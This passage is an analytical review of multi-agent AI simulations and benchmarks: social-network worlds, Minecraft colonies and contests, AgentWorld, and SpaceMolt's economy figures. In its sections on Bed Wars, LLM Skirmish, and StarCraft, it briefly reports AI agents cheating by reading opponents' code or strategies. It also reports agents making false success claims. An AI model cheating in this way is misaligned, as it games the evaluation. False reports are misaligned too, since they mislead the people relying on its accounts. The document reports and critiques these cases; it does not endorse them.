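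Alisch and colleagues ran the agents on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They hosted it on their own computers so that it stayed the same in all ten worlds.

The researchers also found a way to question the agents without disturbing them. A question about friendship, asked inside the world, might prompt an agent to write to a friend. So at eleven checkpoints over 65 hours, the software saved each agent's persona, memory and conversation history, then started a copy outside the world and gave it a long set of personality and behaviour tests. The original carried on with no record of the questions.

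In all ten worlds, nearly every agent was in contact with others in the first hours, and then most of these contacts died out. Alisch and colleagues count two agents as in contact during an hour if one messages, mentions or reads the other, and as a lasting pair after seven such hours in a row. Each hour, a pair in contact that is not yet lasting has a 57% chance of losing contact and a 4% chance of becoming a lasting pair. Pairs that are out of contact have only a 1.4% chance of resuming each hour, while lasting pairs have an 81% chance of continuing. If that 81% stayed constant, a pair would remain in contact for about five hours after it first counted as lasting, so "lasting" is relative to a world less than three days old.

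The broad shape of the network was much the same each time. Of 37 measurements, 32 met the study's standard for stability. This lenient standard allows a measurement to vary between worlds by up to 71% of its average, but most varied far less. For example, recipients returned 82% of private-message ties, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The five unstable measurements concerned whether agents preferred others like themselves, and were all close to zero.

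Fifty agents can form 1,225 different pairs, and about 81 became lasting pairs in an average world. To find out whether the same ones kept forming, Alisch and colleagues had to allow for sociable agents, which will often end up together just because they have many partners. They therefore shuffled the partners within each world 400 times while keeping each agent's number of partners fixed, and compared the real worlds with the shuffled ones:

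| Worlds in which the same pair lasted | Pairs observed | Pairs expected after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 544 | 549 |
| At least 2 | 174 | 189 |
| At least 3 | 56 | 53 |
| At least 4 | 23 | 12 |
| At least 5 | 6 | 2 |

Twice as many pairs as expected lasted in four or more worlds, which is good evidence that some agents are drawn to each other, but there were only 23 such pairs. Of the 544 pairs that lasted in any world, 370 did so in exactly one. An average world had 81 lasting pairs, about 37 of which lasted in none of the other nine worlds, so nearly half the lasting pairs that someone saw in a single run would be unique to that run.

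Similar personalities did not explain which agents paired up, but the tone of their first two hours of contact was a better predictor. Two agents that expressed similar emotions unusually strongly became a lasting pair at 1.24 times the normal rate. Alisch and colleagues measured tone by passing the messages through other language models and looking for patterns of internal activity associated with each emotion or trait. They then tested how well tone predicted lasting pairs in a world they had left out of the analysis. Tone scored 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. How much the two agents talked in those two hours, combined with how active they had been before they met, scored 0.75, and adding tone made almost no difference.

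### Other personas and other models

Much of this structure changed when Alisch and colleagues changed the personas or the model. Agents in the original setup had about 3 lasting partners each. With personas from Twin-2K-500, which are based on survey answers from real people, they had 13. The researchers also ran one world each on GLM-4.5-Air and Gemini 3.8 Flash, where agents had 23 and 39 lasting partners out of a possible 49. Neither society narrowed to a few close pairs. The original agents also formed larger groups and more lasting pairs when they had only the public feed.

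Particular pairs did not recur across worlds when another model was used. Ten worlds running on Llama 4 Scout formed a few close pairs, about as sparsely as the original worlds, but no pair lasted in four or more of the ten. If the effect had been as strong as in the original setup, about four such pairs would have been expected, with about a 2% chance of finding none. Three other sets of personas, each run in five worlds, also showed no recurrence. These results are weaker evidence, because the effect also disappears in the original setup when only five of its ten worlds are included.

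So the contraction into pairs depends on the model and the personas, and the finding that the same pairs recur has held up in only one configuration. Alisch and colleagues add that having no goal probably encourages agents to drop contacts. Agents with a shared job would have reasons to stay in touch with more colleagues.

### Swapping memories between agents

Alisch and colleagues used the saved checkpoints for another experiment. In a separate world, they added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. This agent scored far outside the normal range on the personality tests. They then gave its memory to copies of 20 ordinary agents, which kept their own personas. They also did the opposite swap, giving the authoritarian agent the memories of ordinary agents. In both swaps, the agent's test results moved about 60% of the way toward those of the agent whose memory or persona it had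 received.

They also restarted the world itself after swapping a few agents' histories. By then the authoritarian agent had fallen silent. An ordinary agent given the authoritarian agent's memory and conversation history took no actions in 24 hours, compared with 49 actions when it kept its own history. In another swap, an agent named Jacquelynn received the history of a much more active agent, Leonard, and sent 1,148 messages instead of 53. Leonard's regular partner, Mary, stopped writing to Leonard's account and began writing to Jacquelynn's.

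These restarts are better evidence than the mixed town that experience changes an agent, because each has a matching run from the same moment in which nobody swapped anything. But they cover only a few agents for a day, and all 20 memory transplants used the same authoritarian agent. They also complicate comparisons of models in a long-running world, because after two weeks two agents differ in their memories as well as their models, and those memories contain whatever happened to occur in their town.

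### Scarce food and notes for later generations

In the town and the social network, mainly the original agents kept any lasting memory of events. *TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a world in which every agent soon dies. The world starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, all running on the same 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. An agent eats by moving onto a square with food, and dies when its energy runs out or after 100 time steps. It can also spend energy to produce a child with a slightly altered copy of its personality.

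Agents can also leave artefacts, short texts that stay on a square for others to read, edit, take or destroy. A map of food sources can remain for many generations after its author dies. The models do not learn during a run, so knowledge reaches later agents only through these texts and messages between living agents.

The researchers compared eight conditions with five runs each, 40 worlds in all. A run ended when everyone had died or after 3,000 steps. Six of the conditions gave these averages:

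| Condition | Difference from the standard world | Steps before the run ended | Artefacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | None | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Inert | Agents cannot see existing artefacts | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| No Motivation | The prompt gives only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Long Memory | Agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food, and the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
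| Creative | The prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.6 |

The other two conditions removed the agents' personalities and charged energy for each artefact.

Prompting agents to be creative had the largest effect. These agents wrote almost twice as many artefacts as those in the standard world, but rarely looked for food or had children. Their populations lasted 108 steps on average, barely longer than a single lifespan and about a fifteenth as long as in the standard world. That difference is large enough to take seriously even with only five runs per condition. The 5% difference between Core and No Motivation could easily be chance, because run lengths varied widely within each condition.

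Populations in Abundance, where food was plentiful, lasted little more than half as long as those in Long Memory, where it was scarce. Long Memory is a better comparison than the standard world because its agents, like those in Abundance, saw the last 20 steps. Populations with plenty of food also fought more over territory, and one agent announced that it had taken another's energy to "assert dominance in the area". The researchers suggest that scarcity makes cooperation more valuable. But in Abundance they also spread the food evenly over the grid instead of concentrating it in a few places, so the amount of food may not be the whole explanation.

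In the Inert worlds, agents could write artefacts but not read them. These agents were less generous and more aggressive, and split into more separate groups, yet their populations lasted the longest of the six. This makes the Inert worlds the hardest to reconcile with the idea that shared culture helps a society. The researchers attribute the longer survival to a lighter mental load, since the agents had less text to process. If they are right, reading the notes of earlier generations made populations die out sooner, at least for this model.

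When agents could read artefacts, they built on earlier texts. The researchers traced which texts built on which others, and the longest chain had 175 links on average in the standard world, against 102 with abundant food. One chain began with notes about first meetings and grew into rules for sharing energy and then a detailed plan. The Inert worlds had only short chains, but this follows almost directly from the setup, because agents cannot build on texts they cannot see.

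Language models did much of the measuring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the agents' behaviour and scored artefacts for novelty, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reconstructed the chains. The novelty score depends heavily on when an artefact was made. A note reading "Hello, I'm alive!" received the maximum of 5 because it was among the first. The populations' lifetimes are more reliable because the simulator records when agents die.

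Within a community, 41% of agents on average read a given artefact, compared with 6% of agents outside it. The researchers take this as a sign that groups developed their own collective memory. But they had assigned agents to communities partly by who exchanged artefacts with whom, so the grouping method itself accounts for some of the difference.

Late in a single run of *TerraLingua*, some agents left texts ordering everyone to report to a command hub, and others answered with manifestos for freedom and independent collaboration. This shows that agents can produce political conflict in writing without a prompt about politics, but not how often they do so.

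### How far the results repeat

The findings of the three studies rest on very different numbers of worlds, sometimes within the same study:

| Finding | Worlds behind it |
|---|---|
| Crime, survival and voting by model in Emergence World | One published per condition, with unpublished repeats |
| Changes in Claude and Grok agents in the mixed town | One published mixed town |
| Contact narrows to a few lasting pairs | Ten |
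| The same pairs form again | Ten, but not in ten others on a different model |
| Much denser networks with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-4.5-Air | One for each model |
| Creativity prompt shortens a population's life | Five per condition |
| Commands and freedom manifestos | One |

The studies also differ in what stays the same between repeated runs. Alisch and colleagues started every world with the same 50 personas, so they could test whether the same two agents would find each other again. *TerraLingua* drew new personalities and positions for each run, so its results can show whether an average holds across different starting populations, but not whether a particular friendship recurs. Like Alisch and colleagues, Akkil and colleagues started each run with the same characters, but they described the agreement between their runs only in general terms.

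Allowing for these differences, the studies partly agree that the broad character of a society tends to repeat when the model, prompts and world stay the same. Alisch and colleagues have the best evidence for this, and the unpublished runs of Emergence World reportedly fit this pattern. *TerraLingua* is a partial exception, because populations in the same condition could last for very different lengths of time. In a world where everyone can starve, a few early deaths may determine whether the society survives. Details such as who befriends whom repeat much less, and a new model or set of personas can change even the broad pattern.

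Alisch and colleagues also show how a single run can mislead. In their first world on Llama 4 Scout, agents whose emotional tone matched strongly at first contact became lasting pairs at 1.39 times the normal rate, a larger effect than in the original setup. After nine more worlds, the average over all ten was 1.04, too close to 1 to distinguish from no effect. Had they run only the first world, they would have reported that the finding carried over to a second model.

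## Teams of agents given a goal or an opponent

The residents of Emergence World had to stay alive but had no common task, so researchers could judge the towns only by measures such as crime and survival. Other projects give a team a job to finish or another team to beat. In October 2026, 50 agents assigned to build a civilization in Minecraft spent most of three hours in crowded shelters, while a team of four assigned to kill the game's dragon did so in a little over a day.

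### Fifty agents and a civilization

For Civ50, Y Combinator and Olam Labs ran all 50 agents on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Three hours is about nine days and nights in Minecraft. The agents cut down almost every tree within reach in the first 90 seconds. They also began asking Ada, the agent listed first in the directory, to approve their plans. Ada wrote a settlement plan with coordinates for the stores, shelters and crops.

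Then night fell and monsters appeared. A zombie chased an agent called Rafe, who was mining coal, and eventually caught up. Vera killed a zombie and a skeleton while putting up torches in a quarry, made fertiliser from the skeleton's bone, took it to the farm and was killed there by a spider. Of the run's 34 deaths, 22 came in the first 20 minutes, a rate of 1.3 deaths per agent per hour, compared with 0.09 for the rest of the run.

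The agents survived partly by giving up on work, though such a drop could also mean that they had learned to survive. After the third night, with about two hours left, Ada told the colony to stop optional building and distant scouting and to "idle in lit closed shelters until assigned short productive tasks". An agent called Ines managed the food and kept a queue of hungry agents. Nearly 64 minutes into the run, Ines approved one cooked cod from a named chest for Lorcan, whose food level was 3 out of 20, and asked for confirmation once Lorcan had eaten it.

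By the end, the agents had sent about 5,900 messages and set up written rules, permits and appointed operators. The Chinese news item *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that four agents spent 11 minutes discussing who should be the only one to spread fertiliser on a wheat field. Tyson (2026), in *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, called the result a "paralyzing bureaucracy". The headline of Morooka (2026), *50体のAIに『マインクラフト』で文明づくりさせたらどうなるか。“ビビリお役所仕事集団”が誕生した*, describes the agents as, roughly, a bunch of timid bureaucrats.

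It is hard to say how much the paperwork slowed the colony. The famous argument occupied four agents for 11 minutes, so it took up at most 44 of the colony's 9,000 agent-minutes, or half a percent. A better measure would be the share of all actions that agents delayed while waiting for permission. The game also has no test for "thriving", so the verdict that the colony failed is the observers' judgement, though a reasonable one.

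### Where the bureaucracy came from

The rules could have come from the model, the order of the directory, the shortage of food or the harness, and one run is not enough to tell which.

The food shortage was real. Ada's plan lists six wheat plants, and a loaf takes three wheat, so the first harvest would make two loaves for 50 agents. Ada's later memo mentions a single verified fishing rod. A ledger is a sensible response, because without one several hungry agents may walk to the same chest for the same fish. The agents' caution may have made the shortage worse, since an agent who stays in a shelter cannot hunt or look for new land to farm.

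Other rules look like responses to the harness and the game. Ada's memo tells agents to check that the recipient has eaten, because a tool's report of who picked up an item doesn't prove that the right agent got the food. It also bans throwing food to someone in a crowd, where another agent can pick it up. Nobody had a live view of the chests or of everyone's hunger, and agents talked through private messages. An official who collects reports and approves withdrawals makes up for some of that missing information.

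The agent listed first in the directory became the leader, which would have had a 1 in 50 chance of happening if every agent had been equally likely to lead. This is suggestive, but Y Combinator noticed the match afterwards. It would also have looked meaningful if the leader had been the last agent on the list or the first to send a message.

Further runs could test each explanation by changing one part of the set-up:

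| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Run the same colony on another company's model | Far fewer permits and approvals |
| Directory order | Show each agent the names in a different random order | No single leader, or a slower choice of one |
| Scarce food | Start with enough crops and animals for 50 | No rationing, and more building |
| The harness | Add a public chat and a live list of stores and hunger | Fewer requests to Ada and Ines |

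The same runs can test all four changes. Each of the four factors has two versions, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and running each combination once gives eight runs with any given change and eight without it. Testing the changes one at a time would take 40 runs, eight for the original colony and eight for each change. The combined design also shows whether the effect of one change depends on another, for example whether a leader hands out permits only when food is short.

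Y Combinator's newer colony has 25 agents running on GPT-6.1 Terra. Both the number of agents and the model differ from the earlier colony, so if these agents build more and ask for permission less often, nobody will know which change was responsible.

### GPT against Claude

Y Combinator and Olam Labs also set ten agents running GPT-6.1 Sol against ten running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in Bed Wars, a Minecraft contest in which each team defends a bed. Players return after dying as long as their bed is intact, so a team usually wins by breaking the other side's bed and then killing its players. According to 凤凰网, the GPT team used more aggressive and complicated tactics, while the Claude team mostly defended.

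This comparison is complicated because the harness's tool for breaking blocks stopped working properly. The GPT agents worked out what was wrong and shared a workaround, while some Claude agents concluded that the blocks were unbreakable and gave up. A team has to break blocks to reach a bed, so an agent that thinks it can't break them has little reason to attack. Some of the Claude team's defensive play may have resulted from the broken tool. The episode is still useful evidence about how agents deal with a faulty tool, which is a common problem at work. But one agent's discovery can help all ten teammates, so a team's response is closer to one observation than ten.

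The other game was Mindustry, in which players build factories and defences and send units against an opponent in real time. Each side had 50 agents, and GPT won six of the seven games.

If the teams were equally good and the games independent, all 128 possible sequences of seven results would be equally likely. GPT wins at least six games in 8 of them, or about 6%. If nobody predicted in advance which side would win, equally lopsided results for Claude count too, which doubles the chance to 12.5%. Researchers usually want less than 5% before they rule out luck. A 95% confidence interval for GPT's true winning rate runs from about 42% to over 99%.

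GPT was probably the stronger side, but seven games leave a fair amount of doubt. Each game is only one result, even with 100 agents on the map. Another seven games with the same score would make the total 12–2 and lower the 12.5% to 1.3%. By comparison, LLM Skirmish, a tournament in which models write programs that play one-on-one strategy games, lists about 100 matches per model. Claude Opus 4.5 leads its standings with 85 wins and 15 losses, ahead of GPT 5.2. The game and the models differ from Y Combinator's, so the two results don't conflict, but together they are a reason not to conclude that one company's models are better at strategy.

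The reasons for GPT's wins are even less certain. According to 凤凰网, the researchers thought the GPT agents worked like a swarm, dividing tasks finely and messaging constantly, while the Claude agents followed one leader and reached agreement more democratically. They thought the swarm suited a fast game. But a model that responds faster can also act more often in real time, and this alone could decide a close match.

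ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a ZDNet article, adds that the GPT agents looked for source code to gain an advantage and that the Claude agents did not exploit the games in this way. A second-hand summary is weak evidence of cheating, and whether this was cheating also depends on what the agents' instructions allowed. Mindustry is open-source, and reading its code to find the best turret would be fair preparation for a human player. If only one side read the code, though, the score partly measures willingness to look things up.

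GPT-6.1 Sol agents hid in shelters in Civ50 but attacked boldly in Bed Wars, so timidity is not a fixed trait of the model. Heavy messaging and narrow job descriptions appeared in both Civ50 and Mindustry, so they are more likely to be habits of the model. Hierarchy was less consistent, since the Civ50 colony formed around Ada while the Mindustry team reportedly had no such central figure.

### Four agents and a dragon

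Faldor and colleagues gave four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon the goal of killing the dragon, which the game confirms by writing an achievement to the server log. The achievement appeared 27 hours and 14 minutes after the first program ran, by which time the agents had died 605 times. No person intervened, although the server restarted six times.

Ten minutes into the run, an agent called janesick proposed a division of labour. Within a minute, another agent, auratian, proposed a different plan, and a third, gyldenia, replied "Copy that!" After that, gyldenia looked for food, beds and flint, bulicame dug for diamonds, janesick smelted iron and made tools, and auratian prepared a portal to the Nether, an underworld the team had to visit. They lit the portal after an hour and 42 minutes.

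The agents' roles stayed flexible. The food gatherer later destroyed six of the ten crystals that protect the dragon, and the diamond miner struck the final blow. No agent became a full-time manager, whereas in Civ50, Ada at one point stayed to guard the refuge and was available only to cook and check accounts.

To find the dragon, the team needed an underground stronghold somewhere in the world. A special item, the Eye of Ender, flies a short way toward the nearest one when a player throws it. The agent janesick threw two eyes from different places and recorded their flight every 50 milliseconds. Each throw gives a line on the map:

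position = starting point + t × direction

The stronghold should be where the two lines cross, and finding that point means solving two equations for the two unknown distances. The first throw started at (17.5, −164.5) and went in the direction (0.324, −0.946). The lines crossed about 1,280 blocks from there, at (432, −1376), which was 43 blocks from the actual portal room.

Carrying the eyes there was harder. The agent auratian drowned while carrying all twelve, and dropped items disappear after a few minutes. Two agents sent the exact position and the deadline to bulicame, who was eight blocks away and picked up all twelve with two and a half minutes left.

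The fight with the dragon took nearly 14 hours, about half the run. The dragon killed the agents 69 times and kept returning to full health. About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed out that crystals on tall pillars were healing it, and that an agent could stack dirt to reach them and break them by hand. The team destroyed all ten crystals in under five hours. The dragon died 39 minutes after the last one was destroyed, when bulicame had 2.5 of 20 health points left.

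The agents also caught some of each other's errors. One of auratian's programs falsely reported a success, and auratian withdrew the claim two minutes later. One second after burning to death, janesick reported returning with twelve blaze powder, and gyldenia pointed out the contradiction. They did better than the agents in the AI Village, who repeated a false claim about a charity for the rest of a campaign. But they had been instructed to verify results, record lessons for the team and report honestly. The run shows that they could follow such instructions under pressure, but it doesn't show that they would have done this unprompted.

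Faldor and colleagues list several advantages that a human player lacks. Mineflayer reports blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state, and a plugin finds paths around obstacles. Monsters do less damage on the "Easy" setting, and hunger can't kill. The model had also learned a great deal about Minecraft in training. Even so, carrying out the steps for a day is much harder than knowing them in advance, and 22% of the team's 2,783 programs ended in an error.

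This was Faldor and colleagues' first launch, so they didn't pick the best of many attempts. Still, a set-up that works only one time in 20 could succeed on its first try. The players' use of the model cost about $520 at introductory list prices, so ten more runs would cost roughly $5,200, a small sum for a large laboratory.

The run also doesn't show that four agents are better than one. Faldor and colleagues cite a community project in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent had already killed the dragon in September, on the harder "Normal" setting. That agent had 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, while the Gemini agents wrote all their own programs, so the two runs can't be compared fairly. To measure the benefit of a team, researchers would have to give one Gemini agent the same tools, goal and time.

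### Why one team hid and the other kept dying

The two Minecraft runs look like a natural pair, but they differ in almost everything:

| | Civ50 | Google DeepMind's run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 50 on GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 on Gemini 4 Argon |
| Length | 3 hours | 27 hours 14 minutes |
| Goal | "Build a thriving civilization" | Defeat the dragon |
| Sign of success | None in the game | An entry in the server's log |
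| Shared memory | Files with plans, rules and a ration queue | Notes on places, dangers and programming fixes |
| Messages sent per agent per hour | 39 | 2 |
| Deaths per agent per hour | 0.2 | 5.6 |

The successful team, the Gemini agents, died about 25 times as often as the Civ50 agents. In both runs, an agent who died came back but lost what it was carrying. The Civ50 agents did almost anything to avoid dying, while the Gemini agents died on purpose when it helped. Seventeen and a half hours into their run, all four jumped into the void within six minutes of each other because the dragon had got stuck and would reset only if everyone left. The number of deaths is therefore a poor measure of how badly either team did.

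The goal is probably part of the explanation. A team trying to kill a dragon makes no progress by hiding. Thirteen steps lead to the dragon, each needed for the next, so the agents always had something definite to do. A civilization arguably makes progress by keeping everyone alive, so an agent that stays in a shelter isn't obviously doing anything wrong.

Team size also affects coordination and supplies. Four agents have six pairs to coordinate and can live on a little bread from a village, while 50 have 1,225 pairs and strip the land around them within minutes. The message counts overstate how much more the Civ50 agents communicated, because the Gemini agents used a chat that reached everyone, so each message had three readers. If each Civ50 message went to one agent, its agents received about six times as many messages per hour as the Gemini agents, rather than 19 times as many.

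The teams also put different things in their shared memory. Nineteen minutes into the dragon run, gyldenia warned the others about a fault in Mineflayer's crafting function. All four agents used a short workaround, which appears in 655 later programs. A fix like this saves time whenever someone uses it, but the Civ50 ration queue went out of date as soon as somebody ate, so Ines had to keep asking.

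The contrast between Civ50 and the Gemini team calls for caution because Civ50 ran for only three hours. At that point in its own run, the Gemini team had tools, diamonds and a portal, but it would not have all the pearls it needed for another two and a half hours, or understand the crystals for another 18. Civ50 might have recovered with another day.

### One hundred tasks for teams

A benchmark can supply some of the missing comparisons, because researchers can give the same tasks to different teams and to a single agent. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks for teams of 3 to 20 agents in Kaetram, an open-source online role-playing game. In one task, eight agents start in three regions. Two groups cut wood, others mine, a leader coordinates, and a crafter needs both the wood and the mined material to make a pickaxe. A short program then checks whether the pickaxe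 exists.

The agents take turns. In each round, every agent reads a description of its surroundings and makes one tool call. The 13 tools are broad so that the tasks test cooperation rather than skill with the controls. A single "attack", for example, covers walking to a monster, fighting it and collecting what it drops. Agents can't see each other's reasoning or past actions, so they have to use the chat, which uses up a turn. Tasks allow 25 to 55 rounds, far fewer than the dragon run, where players averaged about 6,000 model calls each.

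Besides success, Shu and colleagues measure how much of a team's work was useful. Starting from the action that completed the task, a language model goes backwards through the rounds and marks earlier actions that made it possible, such as handing over the logs for a staff. The score is:

causal collaboration effectiveness = contributing actions / all actions

A team with 12 contributing actions out of 27 scores 0.44. A team that fails its task scores 0, however well it worked. The marking is fairly consistent, because a person agreed with the model on 69 of 84 actions.

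| Model | Tasks solved | Average effectiveness | Effectiveness on solved tasks | Chat messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.32 | 0.61 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.29 | 0.65 | 27 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.21 | 0.57 | 44 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.13 | 0.63 | 8 |

When teams succeeded, around 60% of their actions helped, and this hardly varied between models. Shu and colleagues conclude from the average scores that less than a third of even the best model's actions contributed to success, and that DeepSeek wasted nearly 88% of its actions, but this is misleading because the averages include a zero for every failure. Gemini's average of 0.32 is its success rate of 0.52 multiplied by its score of 0.61 on solved tasks. Dividing DeepSeek's average by its success rate gives 0.63 on solved tasks, which is higher than Gemini's score, though DeepSeek may have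 solved mainly the easier tasks.

The ranking is also uncertain. With 100 tasks per model, the 7-point gap between Gemini and Claude Haiku is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. On 100 task variants generated by Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku scored slightly higher than Gemini, 26% to 24%. All four models are small or old compared with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so the 52% result doesn't show what the best models can do now.

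The more lasting result comes from changing the team and keeping the model, Gemini 3 Flash, the same:

| Set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.7% |
| Silent team with a plan written by people | 17.6% |
| Silent team | 22.9% |
| One agent with every role and item | 28.6% |
| Ordinary team with chat | 52.0% |
| Team with one agent who reads all messages and coordinates | 60.0% |

Most of these percentages fit a sample of 35 tasks, of which the ordinary team would have solved 19 (54.3%), the coordinated team 21, the single agent ten and the silent team eight. The silent team did no better than the single agent, and allowing it to talk more than doubled its successes. Part of the ordinary team's advantage over the single agent may come from being able to take more actions. The single agent averaged 28 rounds per task, which suggests that it had the same round limits as the teams,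 but it could take only one action per round, while a team of ten could take ten.

The human-written plan didn't help the silent team and may have hurt it, although a difference of about two tasks is too small to be sure. Shu and colleagues suggest that agents with fixed assignments got stuck waiting for teammates and couldn't ask what had gone wrong or change the plan. If so, even a good plan helps little unless agents can revise it, which is a reason to value some of Civ50's messages.

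Sending more messages did not always help. GPT-5 Mini sent the most but came third of the four models, and 26% of its actions in failed tasks were chat. Four models are too few to establish how much chat is best, but the content of the messages suggests that timing was a problem. Of the 61 communication errors in Gemini's games, 23 were out-of-date or redundant messages. For example, an agent asked a wizard for news of the sticks after the wizard had already made the staff. Ines had the same difficulty with the ration queue.

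Each agent normally gets a short guide to relevant recipes, monsters and resources. Without it, Gemini's success rate fell from 54.3% to 29.4%, a larger drop than the gap between Gemini and GPT-5 Mini.

### Live opponents and contamination

Fixed tasks like these can end up in the training data of later models, which may then recall a solution instead of working one out, a problem researchers call contamination. SpaceMolt's developers have proposed a benchmark, SMBench, which they argue is contamination-proof because it uses live opponents. They do not appear to have published results as of early December 2026.

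The argument has some force, because a model can't memorise the right answer when it depends on what other agents do. *Agent Island*, a benchmark in which agents cooperate, quarrel and persuade each other until one wins, relies on the same idea, but claims only to "mitigate" contamination. Its ranking is usable because it draws on 999 games among 49 models and includes the uncertainty in each model's skill. GPT-5.5 leads with a score of 5.64, against 3.10 for GPT-5.2. If these scores are on the usual logarithmic scale for such rankings, the odds of GPT-5.5 finishing ahead of GPT-5.2 are e^(5.64 − 3.10), or about 13 to 1.

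But live opponents only partly prevent models from relying on knowledge from training. SpaceMolt's software generates the same map every time, and its guides, command lists and release notes are public. A model trained after they appeared could start with knowledge of trade routes and good ships that an older model would have to discover. The *AgentWorld* experiment with the missing guides suggests that such knowledge can help a great deal. Models can also learn their opponents' habits if records of earlier games enter the training data.

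Agents can also cheat when they play live opponents, and having opponents gives them new ways to do it. The creator of LLM Skirmish, in a post reproduced by HN Showcase, estimates that a third of the code went into securing the game, because GPT 5.2 kept trying to read its opponents' strategies before a match. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) relays a report by the games site Kotaku that a newer OpenAI model apparently began cheating partway through a tournament of StarCraft programs.

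Scores are also hard to compare because the galaxy keeps changing. An agent that joins SpaceMolt in December meets different rules, prices and rivals from one that joined in June, and the established players have had months to grow rich. If a new model earns twice as much as an old one, the market may have been better. The lack of stable conditions for comparison would then be a bigger problem than contamination.

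SMBench could avoid much of this by running separate seasons, each with a newly generated map, equal starting funds and fixed rules. Every model would use the same harness and play many games, and a few agents whose models never change would play every season as a reference. The developers could then tell whether a rising score meant a better model or weaker opposition. The benchmark would be more like a series of closed experiments than the open galaxy SpaceMolt runs today.

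## What records from open worlds show

SpaceMolt's galaxy soon had more players than any of the closed worlds, and members of the public supplied almost all of them. On 18 February 2026, 18 days after the launch, SpaceMolt's developers published these totals:

| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| Registered players | 1,663 |
| Most players online at once | More than 370 |
| Factions (player-made alliances) | 31 |
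| Chat messages | 38,398 |
| Captain's Log entries | 3,348 |
| Jumps between star systems | 11,173 |
| Ships lost | 325 |

That is about 23 chat messages, two log entries and seven jumps per registered player. A jump takes a minute at most, so many players probably stopped soon after they joined. PC Gamer counted 291 agents online when it published its article.

One agent, VoidBlade, did most of the fighting. It had destroyed 119 (75%) of the 158 computer-controlled pirates that players had killed, and was the only player to have destroyed other players' ships, 12 in total. At least 313 of the 325 ships lost were not destroyed by other players. The developers joked that sycophantic models make peaceful space travellers. Sycophancy may be one reason for the peace, but police also protect new players near the empires' home stations, and the skill file offers piracy as only one of several playstyles.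 A single owner who answered "pirate" could account for every attack by one player on another.

### Two counts, one day apart

On 19 February, SpaceMolt's developers published a second set of totals, and several are hard to reconcile with those of the day before:

| Measure | 18 February | 19 February |
|---|---|---|
| Registered players | 1,663 | 2,304 |
| Factions | 31 | 41 |
| Trades matched | 30,940 | 169,634 |
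| Buy and sell orders | 11,113 placed since launch | About 53,800 open |
| Credits in circulation | 28.8 million | 179.9 million |

The rise of 641 players is just about possible. The busiest day up to then had brought 394 sign-ups, but if the developers took one count early on 18 February and the other late on 19 February, the rise would average about 320 sign-ups a day over nearly two days.

The trade totals, however, imply 138,694 trades between the two counts. According to SpaceMolt, the total had reached about 440,000 by 20 March, so trades averaged about 9,300 a day over the month after the second count. The disputed interval would have had 15 times that daily average.

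The later figure of 53,800 open orders probably includes orders from the automated station managers. According to the 18 February post, players had placed 11,113 orders since the launch. For all 53,800 to be theirs, they would have had to place over 42,000 more in a day or two.

Different definitions probably explain much of the gap in credits too. The later total covers wallets, storage and escrow, while the earlier post does not define its total. The 33 managers each started with a million credits, which accounts for little more than a fifth of the 151 million gap.

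Some of the trades may have been station managers trading with themselves. According to SpaceMolt's release notes, on 13 February the developers let managers match their own buy and sell orders to keep orders from piling up at quiet stations. Later that day, they fixed a fault that made managers bid for goods they were already selling. The developers have not published how many of the trades were of this kind, so self-trading is only a possible cause of the high count.

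Other figures in the two posts need similar care:

- The 18 February post gives 102,648 ticks. At ten seconds each, that is 11.9 days, not 18. The March post dates the game's continuous run from 6 February, which fits. If the chat total also starts then, agents sent about 3,200 messages a day, against 2,100 if it starts at the launch.
- The 19 February post gives about 23 open orders per "active player". Dividing 53,800 by all 2,304 registered players gives the same number, so "active" here means anyone who ever signed up.
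- The same post dates the exchange to 13 February, but SpaceMolt's release notes for 11 February already describe players trading on it. The totals therefore cover more than the six days in the post's title.
- The developers counted 99 releases by 18 February, while SpaceMolt's release notes number that day's last entry 373. Version 0.99 came out that day, so the 99 may simply be the version number.

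At 373 releases in 18 days, the developers changed the software about 20 times a day, even faster than later in the year.

The raw data could settle some of these questions. The developers published a dataset called "game-economy" on SpaceMolt's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, apparently in July 2026. It could explain the February jump only if it goes back that far and separates station managers from players.

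### Who owns the galaxy

The developers' most quoted economic finding is that a small minority of players own nearly everything. They have published the share three times, the last time in April, in SpaceMolt's update on the game's second month:

| Date | Registered players | Credits in circulation | Share held by the richest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February | 2,304 | 179.9 million | About 90% |
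| 20 March | More than 3,400 | More than 700 million | 83% |
| 13 April | More than 4,735 | More than 1.1 billion | 89% |

New accounts alone can produce a rise like the one from 83% to 89%, even if the rich are not pulling further ahead. Suppose a galaxy has 100 players. The richest 10 hold 80% of the credits, the next 10 hold 10%, and the other 80 share the rest. Then 100 new players arrive with almost nothing. The richest tenth is now 20 players, and they hold 90%, although nobody has gained or lost a credit.

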